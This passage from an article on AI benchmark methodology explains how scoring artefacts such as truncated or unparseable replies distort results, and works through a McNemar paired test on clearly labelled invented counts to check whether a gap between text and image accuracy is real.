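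A score below guessing is a useful warning that the result may not reflect the model's ability. Vals AI lists Qwen 3.5 Plus at 22.77 percent on four-option questions and Qwen 3.5 Flash at 81.91 percent. Plus almost certainly isn't that much worse at the subject matter. Its replies were more likely cut off or unreadable to the scoring program. In tests by Torres-Camps and colleagues, two Gemma models scored 18.8 percent on five-option questions because they didn't keep to the required answer format.

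Benchmark reports should include the token limit, the share of replies that reached it, and the average reply length for image and text problems, since skipped steps and unfinished answers can both add to the gap. They should also publish the saved replies so that others can rescore them, and either publish the image files or give the font, letter size, resolution and canvas size.

### Testing whether a gap is real

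Because the text and image versions contain the same problems, a report can also compare the results problem by problem. Suppose a model takes a test of 500 problems in both forms, with these invented results:

| | Solved as image | Missed as image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved as text | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Missed as text | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| Total | 377 | 123 | 500 |

The model scores 80.0 percent on text and 75.4 percent on images, a gap of 4.6 points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, ignores the 443 problems with the same outcome in both forms. If the form made no difference, the other 57 would be equally likely to go either way, so about 28 or 29 should be solved only as text. The test measures how far the actual split of 40 to 17 is from an even one:

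χ² = (40 − 17)² / (40 + 17) = 529 / 57 = 9.28

If the form made no difference, a value this large would turn up only about twice in a thousand tests, so the gap is very unlikely to be chance. The standard error of the gap is

√(40 + 17 − (40 − 17)² / 500) / 500 = 0.015, or 1.5 points

which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.7 to 7.5 points.

Treating the two scores as coming from different sets of problems would give a standard error of 2.6 points and an interval from about −0.6 to 9.8, so the gap would look like it might be due to chance. The paired test is more sensitive here because most problems are either easy for the model in both forms or hard in both, and the test removes that shared variation.

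The paired test needs more than the two accuracy scores. The same 80.0 and 75.4 percent could come from 100 problems solved only as text and 77 solved only as images. In that case, χ² = 529 / 177 = 2.99, and chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8 percent of the time. A report should therefore publish the result for each problem, or at least the four counts in the table.

Some outcomes may differ between the text and image versions only because a model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Running the text version twice shows how often that happens. The same test works for the reading loss and the residual loss. A study of many models should set a stricter significance threshold, because at the usual 5 percent level, about two of 42 models would appear to have a gap by chance even if none did.
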